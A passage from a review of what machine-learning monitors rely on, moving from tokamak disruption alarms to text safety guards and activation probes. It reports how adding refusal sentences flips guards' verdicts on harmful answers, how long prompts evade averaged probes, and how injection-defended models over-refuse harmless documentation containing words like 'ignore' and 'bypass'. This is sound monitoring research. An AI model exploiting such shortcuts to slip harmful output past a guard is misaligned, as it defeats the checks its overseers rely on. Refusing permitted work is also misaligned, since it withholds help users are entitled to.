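Kates-Harbeck and colleagues built a recurrent network, which carries memory from one millisecond to the next, so it can respond to slow trends. They trained it on data from JET and from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. *Fully Convolutional Spatio-Temporal Models for Representation Learning in Plasma Science* (Dong, Felker and colleagues, 2020) lists its inputs as 14 single-valued signals and two profiles, which show electron temperature and density from the centre of the plasma to its edge. The single-valued signals include the plasma current, radiated power,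 heating power, locked-mode amplitude and q95. Several of these signals are unavailable on JET.

To measure how important each signal was on DIII-D, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues trained some networks on one signal alone and others on all signals but one. They scored each network by its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect alarm. The locked-mode signal, plasma current, radiated power, q95 and the profiles consistently carried a large amount of information. Adding a signal nearly always improved the network or did little harm. They concluded that developers of deep networks needn't spend much time selecting signals, though selection had been essential for older methods.

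Each test compared separately trained networks, so the results describe what Fisher and colleagues call algorithm reliance, not how much any one network relies on a feature. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues also warn that neither test measures interactions between features well and that the results vary between training runs, so only the general trends are meaningful.

A data error affected one of the rankings. DIII-D's records of heating power switched from megawatts to kilowatts around discharge 156,000, and nobody corrected for this before training. The earlier discharges therefore looked as if they had almost no heating. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues think their study probably underestimates the importance of heating power. The ranking is therefore unreliable as evidence about the physics, but it could still accurately describe the networks, which may have learned to ignore a corrupted signal.

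Dong and colleagues' results show that the value of an input also depends on how early the alarm must come. For a recurrent network on DIII-D, adding the profiles left the AUC at 0.93 with a 30-millisecond warning but raised it from 0.72 to 0.80 with a one-second warning. When Dong and colleagues trained a convolutional network on DIII-D and tested it on JET, adding the profiles lowered the AUC from 0.91 to 0.86, possibly because the profiles are smooth fitted curves on DIII-D and noisy raw measurements on JET. In the 2019 study, however, the profiles slightly improved the same kind of transfer.

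### Replacing one signal during a discharge

Tang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of AI/DEEP learning disruption predictor into a plasma control system*, adapted the recurrent network to run on DIII-D and added a score for each signal. They leave the trained network alone, replace one signal at a time and compare the outputs:

S_i = | f(all signals) − f(signal i replaced) |

The score comes from replacing each signal in turn with a typical value from harmless discharges, or with zero for networks trained to cope with missing signals. The two versions gave broadly similar results. Unlike the retraining tests, this score measures how much a particular network relies on a signal at a particular moment, and it needs only one extra run per signal.

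In one discharge, density had the highest score while impurities entered the plasma and the density rose. About a second later, when the alarm went off, core radiation and q95 had the highest scores. A single ranking for the whole discharge would have hidden this change. In another discharge, the sensitive signals at the time of the alarm included internal inductance, q95 and density.

Modes locked in both discharges, yet the locked-mode signal had little effect on either alarm. This seems to conflict with the 2019 study, where that signal was among the most informative. In the first discharge, this may be because the mode developed only after the alarm. In the second, the mode locked at about the time of the alarm, so other signals may already have carried enough evidence. The locked-mode signal would then be redundant, like the toy monitor's keyword when the tag is present. Replacing it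 together with the signals that usually change alongside it would test for this redundancy.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores correlations between signals. An operator who adjusted the highest-scoring quantity wouldn't necessarily make a disruption less likely.

Retraining the network with a signal for magnetic disturbances that are still rotating made it raise alarms more than 100 milliseconds earlier on average. In one harmless discharge, such a disturbance appeared for about a second, but the network's output stayed low. The new signal's effect therefore seems to depend on the other signals, and a single average score for it would combine discharges where it matters greatly with others where it hardly matters. The signal can't yet be used in a live alarm because DIII-D's software calculates it after the discharge.

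### Adding noise in a middle layer

Yang, Xia and colleagues, in *In-depth research on the interpretable disruption predictor in HL-2A*, used noise instead of a fixed replacement. Their network for HL-2A, a tokamak in Chengdu, processes 24 signals separately in its early layers and merges them in the middle. They added random noise to one signal's values just before the merge and measured how much the final output changed. At that point, the values of each signal have a roughly bell-shaped distribution and a similar scale, so the same noise disturbs each signal to a similar degree. Only the later layers have to run again for each signal.

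Yang and colleagues checked the scores against the causes of 613 disruptions, which they had identified by hand. For each cause c and signal s, they calculated

importance(c, s) = average score of s in disruptions with cause c − average score of s in all discharges

The results matched expectations for five of the six causes. Density stood out in disruptions caused by excessive density, vertical position in those caused by vertical movement, and the magnetic probes in those caused by locked modes. Radiation measurements and the safety factor also stood out for the causes they correspond to. The pattern for horizontal movement was unclear, perhaps because other causes also push the plasma sideways. Subtracting the overall average highlights what distinguishes each cause, so a signal that mattered equally in every alarm would score zero.

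They then trained a simple classifier to predict the cause of a disruption from its 24 importance scores alone. After they excluded the rarest cause, the classifier was right for 431 of 605 disruptions, or 71.2%. Always guessing the most common cause, locked modes, would have been right 42% of the time. The scores contain information about the cause, but so do the raw signals, and some of that information could reach the scores even if the network were badly trained. Repeating the test on a network with random weights would show how much of the classifier's accuracy depends on what the original network learned.

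### Occlusion and gradients at JET

Bonalumi, Aymerich and colleagues (2024), in *eXplainable artificial intelligence applied to algorithms for disruption prediction in tokamak devices*, compared two methods on one convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image. Each image holds 200 milliseconds of data in 132 rows. Density and temperature take up 54 rows each, ordered from the centre of the plasma to its edge, and radiation takes up the other 24. Internal inductance and a locked-mode signal enter the network after the first filters.

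The occlusion test covered patches of the image with a constant value and recorded the change in output. The saliency maps used gradients calculated by guided backpropagation, stopping at the second set of filters. Radiation was the most important input by both methods, followed by central temperature. Density had a minor role, while inductance and the locked-mode signal mattered only near the alarm.

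Occlusion had its largest effects in the most recent part of each image, where signs of a disruption first appear. The saliency maps did not show this pattern because they averaged many overlapping images. They also gave radiation more importance than occlusion did, even when the radiation data showed nothing unusual. Both results can be right, because the gradients used in saliency maps measure only the effect of a small change, while occlusion hides part of the image.

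The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bonalumi and colleagues looked for occlusion settings at which the methods gave consistent results. Occlusion depends on the size of the patch, its value and how far it moves each time.

Bonalumi and colleagues used known types of disruption as a further check. They chose 87 discharges, some harmless and the rest showing one of two patterns before the disruption. In *edge cooling*, the temperature collapses at the edge of the plasma, and in *temperature hollowing*, it falls in the centre, often because impurities have collected there. The training labels didn't distinguish between the two patterns. The researchers timed each event with a radiometer, a different instrument from the one that supplied the network's temperature profiles, and averaged the saliency maps around those times.

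The gradient peaked near the edge for edge cooling and in the centre for hollowing, where the average gradient at the edge was zero. Five edge-cooling discharges also had zero gradient at the edge. In the example examined, radiation had already triggered the alarm when the cooling began. The network's output had saturated by then, so the zero gradient doesn't establish that the network ignores the edge.

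Bonalumi and colleagues take the overall pattern as strong evidence that the network recognises both events. But the output of guided backpropagation hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, so it may mark the edge just because the image changes there. Covering the edge and centre in turn, a method called occlusion, would be a more direct test. Bonalumi and colleagues used only saliency maps here because occlusion's many settings made it hard to treat all the discharges alike.

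### Tree models and newer interpretable alarms

Other groups avoid some of these difficulties by using decision trees or inputs with a clear physical meaning. *IDP-PGFE* (2022) describes an alarm for the J-TEXT tokamak that uses physical markers of disruption and SHAP. The same team had earlier applied SHAP to tree models for J-TEXT and HL-2A.

SHAP rankings are hard to compare between machines because, as *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation* (2023) notes, the mix of disruption types in the data can change the order. The paper therefore compares the direction of each feature's effect. A feature scores +1 if high values push the output the same way in a model trained on the EAST tokamak's own data and in a cross-tokamak model, and −1 if they don't. Higher density, for example, should count towards a disruption wherever density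 ranks. This check is sensible for an input whose effect always has the same direction, but it would fail for one like the valves in the exclusive-or alarm, whose effect changes direction depending on another input.

Faulty data can affect tree models too. In *Tokamak disruption prediction using different machine learning techniques*, Croonen, Amaya and Lapenta (2020) found that heating power had low importance in a random forest trained on JET data, which they attribute to missing records they had filled with zeros. The rate of change of the plasma's stored energy ranked last, probably because its signal was noisy. In a version designed to work on several machines, they divided the radiated power by a quantity calculated from those two poor signals, and the resulting fraction became the least important input. Radiation can therefore rank first in one JET model and last in another, partly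 because of how the developers encode it.

Rankings can also change within one machine. In *Interpretable statistical feature engineering for early disruption prediction*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) summarised each of six signals from India's ADITYA tokamak by five statistics, such as its mean and variance. They used a decision tree to select the important statistics for each of seven periods, which all began at the start of the discharge and ended 20 to 50 milliseconds later. Only one of the 30 statistics, the mean of a signal labelled C-III, was selected for all seven periods. It is unclear what this signal is, because the paper's written list of instruments includes loop voltage where its tables have C-III. Forests of decision trees trained on the selected statistics performed about as well as those trained on all 30, so different subsets probably contain much of the same information.

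False alarms also provide clues about what a network responds to. *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025) reports that false alarms correlated with plasma instabilities labelled by experts. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues traced one of theirs to a minor disruption, in which the plasma lost heat but kept its current. Such alarms count as errors because the discharge survived, but they suggest that the network was responding to a real problem in the plasma.

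### Do the studies single out the same signals?

| Study | Machine | Method | Prominent signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kates-Harbeck and colleagues | DIII-D | Retraining with or without one signal | Locked mode, current, radiation, q95 |
| Tang and colleagues | DIII-D | Replacing one signal | Density, radiation, q95, inductance |
| Yang and colleagues | HL-2A | Noise in a middle layer | Different for each cause |
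| Bonalumi and colleagues | JET | Occlusion and gradients | Radiation, central temperature |
| Agarwal and colleagues | ADITYA | Decision-tree selection | Mean C-III |

Radiation is important in most of these studies, but the rankings of the other signals differ. Correlations between signals probably explain some of the disagreement. One version of the alarm in *FusionMAE* (2025) reads 88 signals, and a pretrained model uses the overlap between them to estimate any that are missing or invalid. If the estimates are good, disconnecting an instrument may hardly affect the alarm, although feeding in a wrong value could still change it.

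Correlation between signals can't fully explain why the rankings differ, because retraining a network without a signal and replacing that signal's values in a trained network measure different things. The machines also differ in their instruments and common types of disruption, and some rankings reflect missing records or wrong units. A fair comparison would apply the same tests to one trained network and remove related signals both separately and together.

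The move to deep networks changed the purpose of input analysis but did less to settle which signals matter. In 2004, engineers used saliency to check a short list of inputs. Later researchers fed in more data and tried to explain individual alarms. Their networks are still much smaller than a guard model. The HL-2A baseline has about 100,000 adjustable weights, and Bonalumi and colleagues' network has only two convolutional layers. The networks take 16 or 24 signals, so testing each one separately is easy.

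### What physics supplies that text lacks

Researchers have expectations from physics that don't depend on the network. They know that radiation losses usually precede a fall in temperature, where in the plasma the fall should appear, and that density should matter most near a density limit. They can also time an event with an instrument whose data the network never receives. A guard model's developers can label a prompt as dangerous, but they have no comparable theory of which words should raise the score, in what order, or by how much.

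Knowledge of plasma physics is more useful for confirming expected cues than for finding unexpected ones. A plausible explanation can distract developers from a change of units or a gap in the records. A network trained on several tokamaks might also learn to recognise which machine produced the data. In the data for *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, disruptions end about 15% of the discharges on DIII-D, 22% on Alcator C-Mod and 30% on EAST, so the machine's identity alone would help to predict them. Developers would have to test for this shortcut directly, because plasma physics would not lead them to expect it.

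## What have text safety classifiers been found to rely on?

There is no theory of which words should raise a text classifier's score, so researchers usually start with one suspected cue and test whether the classifier relies on it. The tests differ in strength. A *correlation* shows only that the classifier makes more mistakes on texts that contain the cue. An *edit* measures reliance directly by changing the cue and leaving the rest of the text alone. An *internal intervention* switches off parts of the network to see whether the cue loses its effect.

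### Identity terms

The best-known early case is a toxic-comment classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which Dixon, Li and colleagues studied in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018). The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the classifier gave harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" high toxicity scores.

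They measured the problem with an edit test, putting different identity terms into the same slot in toxic and harmless template sentences. Since only the term changes, any difference in error rates between terms comes from the classifier's response to the term. The sentences are short and artificial, though, so the test is a poor guide to how many real comments the classifier misclassifies. Adding harmless Wikipedia text containing the affected terms to the training data narrowed the differences without reducing overall accuracy.

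The problem has persisted in newer classifiers, as Ravuru and Srivastava's edits of toxic comments showed for BERT and RoBERTa.

### Refusal wording

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that many guard models are more likely to pass a chatbot's harmful answer if it also contains a sentence typical of a refusal. Refusals are usually harmless, but a guard should still flag an answer that contains both a refusal and harmful content.

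They trace the problem to the training data. Developers often collect harmless answers from chatbots trained to refuse dangerous requests, and harmful answers from chatbots without that training. WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, has 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, including 10,651 refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In a second set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A rule that passed every refusal and flagged everything else would be right on 89% of these WildGuardMix answers and 93% of those in GR-Train, without checking whether an answer was dangerous.

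Feng and colleagues tested nine guards from six families by adding three refusal sentences, one at a time, to 282 harmful answers, leaving the prompt and the rest of each answer unchanged. They measured the share of answers for which at least one of the sentences changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that contained no refusal, such as a statement about the capital of France. They then altered seven of the guards to reduce the effect, using a method described below. The table gives the results for sentences placed at the start of the answer.

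| Guard | Refusal sentences | Control sentences | Refusal sentences after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.72% | 0.71% | 2.85% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.71% | 4.98% | 11.70% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 15.96% | 5.67% | 8.51% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.09% | 4.61% | 0.35% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.38% | 4.26% | 0.35% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.87% | 4.96% | 0.35% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.03% | 3.90% | 0.00% |
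| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.57% | 5.28% | Not repaired |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.93% | 3.55% | Not repaired |

WildGuard clearly relies on refusal wording. It initially flagged only 67% of the harmful answers, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The evidence is much weaker for the larger versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, where the gap between refusal and control sentences is about six answers out of 282. In all three families tested at two sizes, the smaller version was generally more affected.

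The effect also depends on how complete the refusal is. For WildGuard, a fragment with no refusal in it changed no verdicts, the opening words of a refusal changed 4.63%, and the full sentence changed 21.35%. This suggests that the guard responds to the refusal itself and not just to particular words in it. The effect also appeared when the sentence was in the middle or at the end of the answer.

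The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker, because it is a correlation across guards. WildGuard and GuardReasoner were trained on the two lopsided data sets and were affected most. The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it and were barely affected. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic harmless answers, many of which offer other help or explain the danger instead of just refusing. Such answers make refusal wording less useful for telling harmless answers from harmful ones. But the guards also differ in their underlying language models and other training data. Training one guard twice, with and without harmful answers that contain a refusal, would test the explanation directly.

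### Masking the responsible components

Feng and colleagues also looked for the parts of each network that produce the effect. They considered the attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention layer, and the neurons in the layers between attention layers. They gave each head and neuron a gate with a value of 1 or 0, then trained only the gates and left the guard's own weights unchanged.

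The gates split the guard into two networks. One keeps the components whose gates are 1, and the other, the complement, keeps those whose gates are 0. Training minimises

10 × (error of the kept network on correct verdicts) + (error of the complement on shortcut verdicts) + 10 × (share of components in the complement)

The shortcut verdicts came from up to 300 training cases in which a refusal sentence had changed a guard's verdict. The first two terms push components that produce the shortcut into the complement and keep those needed for correct verdicts in the other network. The third term keeps the complement small. After training, the researchers permanently set the output of the complement's components to zero, which affected 0.7% to 8.6% of all components, depending on the guard.

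The repair lowered the share of changed verdicts from 16.39% to 3.44% on average across the seven guards. The training cases had refusal sentences only at the start of the answer, but the share also fell for sentences in the middle (from 7.66% to 2.28%) and at the end (from 12.17% to 2.82%). The same components seem to produce much of the effect wherever the sentence appears. The share fell by a similar proportion on two other data sets. The repair worked least well on GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

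The five guards that report separately whether an answer is a refusal could still recognise real refusals after the repair, identifying 96.89% of them compared with 98.88% before. Their judgements of harm and refusal were already partly separate before the repair. When a refusal sentence changed Qwen3Guard 8B's verdict on harm, it also changed the guard's refusal label in only 18.6% of cases, compared with 65.5% for GuardReasoner 1B.

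A lower share of changed verdicts is not enough to show that a repair has worked, because the share also falls when the guard misses harmful answers from the start and has no correct verdict to reverse. Masking only neurons in WildGuard brought the share down to zero, but the guard then flagged just 30% of harmful answers. Masking only heads did little damage but left the share at 16.01%, so the researchers masked both.

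The repair may have succeeded partly by making the guards more inclined to answer "harmful", since a guard with that inclination changes its verdict less often. On the main test set, the repaired Llama Guard 3 1B caught 77% of harmful answers, up from 64%, but judging from its other reported scores, the share of its alarms that were correct fell from about 70% to 56%. Repeating the control sentences on the repaired guards, or masking the same number of randomly chosen components, would help show how much of the improvement is specific to refusal wording.

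### Position and sudden jumps

An ordinary guard model is trained only to predict a verdict. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encourages shortcuts, because a guard can get the right verdict from a few telling words and ignore the rest. Most guards also process text from left to right, so a token's activations cannot reflect anything that comes after it.

Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, asks which label better explains the text. It is based on a *masked diffusion* language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. The guard hides some of the text and predicts the missing words twice, once with the label "unsafe" in view and once with "safe". The score is

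s = log p(text | context, unsafe) − log p(text | context, safe)

and the guard raises an alarm if s is above 0. Suppose only one word is hidden, and the model gives it a probability of 0.02 under "unsafe" and 0.01 under "safe". Then s = log 2 ≈ 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 2/3 that the text is unsafe. In practice, the guard hides 15% of the words at a time, scales the result up to the whole text and averages over three random choices for each label.

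This design makes it harder for a classifier to ignore most of the text during training. Shortcuts are still possible because the score adds up evidence from separate words, and one word that is far more likely under "unsafe" than under "safe" can dominate the sum.

Lek and colleagues tested the effect of position by putting the decisive words at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and adding varying amounts of harmless filler. LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best performance throughout, while several ordinary guards did much worse when the decisive words came early in a long prompt. They report these results only as curves, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with other findings.

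In another test, they revealed prompts from left to right in steps of 10% and recalculated the score each time. The ordinary guards' scores often jumped from low to near certainty when a suspicious fragment appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's changed more gradually. A jump is weak evidence of a shortcut, because sometimes a single word does make a request dangerous and the score should rise sharply. The test also gives the guards unfinished sentences, which they may rarely have seen in training.

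In a third test, which is easier to interpret, the researchers attached each of 250 safe answers to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, and asked the guards to judge only the answer. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the share of answers judged unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3, but only 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The share changed by less than 1 point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and answers. The answers were safe with either prompt, so the large changes show that some guards rely on the prompt when they should be judging the answer. Some influence from the prompt is reasonable when an answer's meaning depends on the question, as with a bare "yes".

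These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training objective, because LLaDA-Guard also differs from the other guards in processing text in both directions. Lek and colleagues compared the two ways of reaching a verdict within LLaDA-Guard. Predicting the verdict directly, with the same weights, lowered its F1 score by about four points on average. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But this comparison didn't test the effect of position, and the weights had been trained for the other method. A fairer test would train the same two-way model to predict verdicts directly and then repeat the position test.

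### Trigger words in harmless text

Guards also wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito. On a collection of such prompts, WildGuard flagged 23% and LLaDA-Guard 12%. The 27-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma flagged only 2%, but it also had a very low F1 score on other tests, so it may simply flag few prompts of any kind, including harmful ones.

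A second collection groups harmless prompts by how many words they contain that are typical of *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text a language model reads. Granite Guardian flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word, 5.31% with two and 10.62% with three. For Qwen3Guard, the figures were 0%, 0.88% and 3.54%, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none. The three groups contain different prompts, so these results are correlations. The counts are also small, since Qwen3Guard's 3.54% is only four prompts.

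*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reports much higher figures for language models trained to resist prompt injection. These models do the user's work and also decide whether to refuse, so they are not separate monitors. But developers may face the same problem when they train a monitor on similar examples.

The test used 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". About half covered general topics, such as ignoring spaces when comparing two versions of a file. The rest covered security topics, such as bypassing certificate checks on a developer's own test system. The table shows the share that each model wrongly refused.

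| Defence and model | General topics | Security topics |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama 3 | 70.0% (21 of 30) | 71.0% (22 of 31) |
| SecAlign, Llama 3 | 3.3% (1 of 30) | 45.2% (14 of 31) |
| SecAlign, Mistral | 6.7% (2 of 30) | 64.5% (20 of 31) |

StruQ trains a model to keep instructions separate from data by marking each with special tags. SecAlign trains it to prefer safe responses to ones that carry out an attack. Li and Zhao conclude that models trained with StruQ react to trigger words in any context, while those trained with SecAlign react to trigger words combined with security vocabulary.

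Li and Zhao chose the samples to expose failures, looking for texts that an undefended model accepted and a defended one refused. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often these models refuse harmless text in general, and the undefended models' 0% false refusal rate is partly a result of the selection.

The data also don't fully support the explanation. If SecAlign's refusals depend on an interaction between trigger words and security topics, removing either should prevent most of them. But every sample contained a trigger word, so security vocabulary alone might be enough to cause a refusal. Testing this would require security documentation without trigger words, ideally made by editing the same texts. Without that comparison, the evidence that SecAlign relies on trigger words is only correlational. On 97 harmless agent tasks, the Llama 3 model with SecAlign also refused 47% at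 the first step, before it had read any outside text, compared with 1% for the undefended model, so some of its refusals must have a broader cause than the wording of documents.

### Guards that highlight their own reasons

Some guards give an explanation along with the verdict. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LEG, which labels a prompt safe or unsafe and highlights the words that supposedly justify an "unsafe" verdict. Its largest version has 304 million weights, far fewer than most guard models.

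LEG learns what to highlight from word labels written by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. For each training prompt, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini why the prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, so one question always contained a false assumption. Each question also asked for a list of words. The researchers kept only the words that appeared in both lists, and only if GPT-4o-mini classified the prompt correctly both times. For a request to hack an account and steal personal data, this left "hack" and "steal personal data". The procedure produced word labels for 66% to 86% of the prompts, depending on the data set. LEG learned only the verdict from the other prompts.

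Both outputs start from the same list of activations h_i for each token i. LEG computes a weighted average of these, v = Σ_i α_i·h_i, and then

verdict = softmax(W_p·v + b_p)

label for token i = softmax(W_t·h_i + b_t)

where the α_i, W_p, W_t and the constants b_p and b_t come from training. The token labels do not appear in the formula for the verdict. If a developer replaced W_t with random numbers after training, the highlighted words would change completely and every verdict would stay the same.

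Good agreement with annotators therefore cannot show that the verdict depends on the highlighted words. Even if the verdict relied on the length of the prompt, the highlighting output could still mark "bomb" in every request for a bomb, because it was trained to match the annotators' labels.

On test prompts from the same sources as its training data, the largest LEG matched GPT-4o-mini's word labels with F1 scores of 79.60, 75.83 and 65.99. SHAP scored between 21 and 46 on the same prompts when applied to a similar classifier without the highlighting. Islam and Surdeanu take this as evidence that explaining a classifier after training works less well, but SHAP was used for a different task, finding the words that affected that classifier's output. If the classifier relied on a word that GPT-4o-mini had labeled irrelevant, finding that word would lower SHAP's score.

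The labels are also uncertain. One human expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each of the three data sets, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini was moderate. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Many disagreements were over how much of a phrase to mark, for example "kill" or "kill someone".

To test separately whether the guard depended on the highlighted words, Islam and Surdeanu masked the ones LEG had highlighted most confidently and ran the guard again. The table gives the F1 score of the largest version's verdicts.

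| Words masked | Trained and tested on AEGIS2.0 | Trained and tested on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.75 | 87.97 |
| 1 | 66.11 | 83.91 |
| 2 | 50.31 | 80.15 |
| 3 | 37.80 | 77.68 |

These results are much better evidence than agreement with labels. The AEGIS2.0 version clearly relies on the highlighted words or on the meaning they give the prompt. The WildGuardMix version kept most of its performance without them, so it must get much of its evidence from the rest of the text. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the explanations are faithful in both cases. Masking the same number of random words would show how much of each drop comes from damage to the text, and masking words that LEG did not highlight would show what its explanations leave out.

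Training on word labels may still improve the verdicts. The largest LEG trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts with alarming words, compared with 6.4% for the same network trained without word labels. The training data mattered more, as LEG's false alarm rate was 22.0% when trained on AEGIS2.0.

Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, such as GuardReasoner, can have the same weakness. Adding a refusal sentence changed up to 22% of GuardReasoner's verdicts on harmful answers. In some cases, Feng and colleagues added two different refusal sentences to the same harmful answer, and GuardReasoner's reasoning ended in "harmful" for one and "unharmful" for the other.

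## What do probes on a language model's activations rely on?

A guard model reads words, so a developer can test whether it relies on a word by deleting that word and running the guard again. An activation probe reads thousands of unnamed numbers for every token. To find out what it relies on, an auditor has to correctly identify both the pattern in the activations that raises the probe's score and the property of the text that produces this pattern.

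### Training a linear probe

To train a linear probe, developers collect texts, label each one 1 (dangerous) or 0 (harmless), run the language model on them and record its activations at one layer. They then look for the weights w and the constant b that best predict the labels. If f is the average of w·x_j over the tokens, y is the label and p = σ(f + b) is the predicted probability of danger, where σ is the sigmoid function, training minimises

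−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

over all the texts. The language model itself doesn't change. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of the model and made 1,000 passes through the training data.

The trained probe has one weight per activation dimension. These weights are easy to inspect, but they don't show which features the probe relies on, because a language model represents each property of a text across many dimensions and uses each dimension for many properties. A large weight on dimension 2,071, for example, could reflect threats, computer code, formal English or all three.

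A dimension can also have a large weight because it is a suppressor variable, like breakfast in the diabetes test. Suppose one activation is a₁ = h + s and another is a₂ = s. Here h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, and s measures how technical the wording is, which is unrelated to harm. The best probe computes a₁ − a₂ = h, so it gives a₂ a weight of −1.

In this example, harm moves the activations along the direction (1, 0), while the probe's weights are (1, −1). An auditor can recover the direction of harm by subtracting the average activations of harmless texts from those of harmful ones, which gives the *difference of means*. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the choice between the difference of means and a probe's weights matters. They trained bird classifiers to ignore the background of a photograph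 by penalising reliance on one direction in the activations. Accuracy on the worst group of images was about 90% when they used the difference of means between water and land backgrounds, and about 80% when they used the weights of a probe fitted to detect the background.

### Probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes in the public versions of Gemini. The table gives error rates for three probe designs, none trained on very long prompts. The averaged probe is the linear one described above. The attention probe passes the activations through a small network, then takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations. The windowed probe takes such an average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

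| Error | Averaged | Attention | Windowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% |
| Missed attacks disguised by known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% |

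An averaged score depends on what fraction of the prompt is dangerous. A 100-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt supplies about 0.01% of the average, which probably explains why the averaged probe missed nearly all such attacks. The score of the highest-scoring window doesn't shrink as the prompt grows. What a probe relies on therefore depends partly on how it combines tokens, which can't be discovered by inspecting w.

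All three probes raised false alarms far more often on harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, than on ordinary coding prompts. This is consistent with the probes responding partly to the topic, although the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways. Kramár and colleagues also weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a security question when choosing the thresholds, which allows more false alarms on security questions.

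Using a probe for most prompts and sending the 8% with the least certain probe results to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide.

### Honest texts that look deceptive

Deception is a difficult target for a probe because a lie can look just like a joke, a mistake or a line in a play. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The instruction-pair probe was trained on replies that followed instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the role-play probe on scenes in which a character has a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that resemble deceptive situations but in which the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, so any alarm is a false positive.

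| The model's task | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactual statements, or reciting a line as an actor | 87% to 100% for both probes |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the instruction-pair probe |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, or translating a lie | Below 36% for both probes |

The probes clearly respond to something other than an intention to deceive. Gupta and colleagues suggest role-play, factual errors or the topic of deception, but their prompts often combine these cues, so the results can't separate them. Testing the probes on an actor reciting a true line, and on a plain factual error outside any game, would help to separate them.

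Translations and paraphrases contain the same kind of lies as the recital but set off far fewer alarms, so deceptive content is not enough by itself to set off the probe. In the examples, the model also adds remarks about its translation or paraphrase, and these may have lowered the score, which is averaged over the whole reply. The alien may have set off few alarms because it sometimes told the truth. In the one example given, it correctly names Russia as the largest country.

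Gupta and colleagues caution that their results for these two probes may not hold for other designs, training data or models. The two probes differed greatly on the medieval peasant even though both use activations from the same language model, which supports that caution.

### Hiding the end of the statement

The instruction-pair design is meant to prevent a probe from learning whether a statement is true. Each training example contains an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by a factual statement as the model's reply. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. Developers leave out the activations of the reply's last five tokens, so the probe is trained only on those from an opening such as "The blue whale is the", which could still lead to a true or a false statement.

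*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used this design with dozens of instructions on the nine-billion-weight Gemma 2 model. It tested the probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive replies. The standard instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689. The best single pair of instructions, chosen on separate data, raised it to 0.721.

Choosing the best probe for each collection after seeing the results gave a score of 0.797. This is somewhat too high, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck. Natarajan and colleagues therefore chose the best probe on half of each collection and tested it on the other half. It was again the best in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the best instruction does seem to depend on the kind of deception.

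On one dataset, in which a model is under pressure to contradict facts it knows, the standard probe scored 0.374, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Honest replies therefore usually got higher deception scores than lies. In one example, the model is told to protect Boeing's reputation but answers a damaging question truthfully, and the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive.

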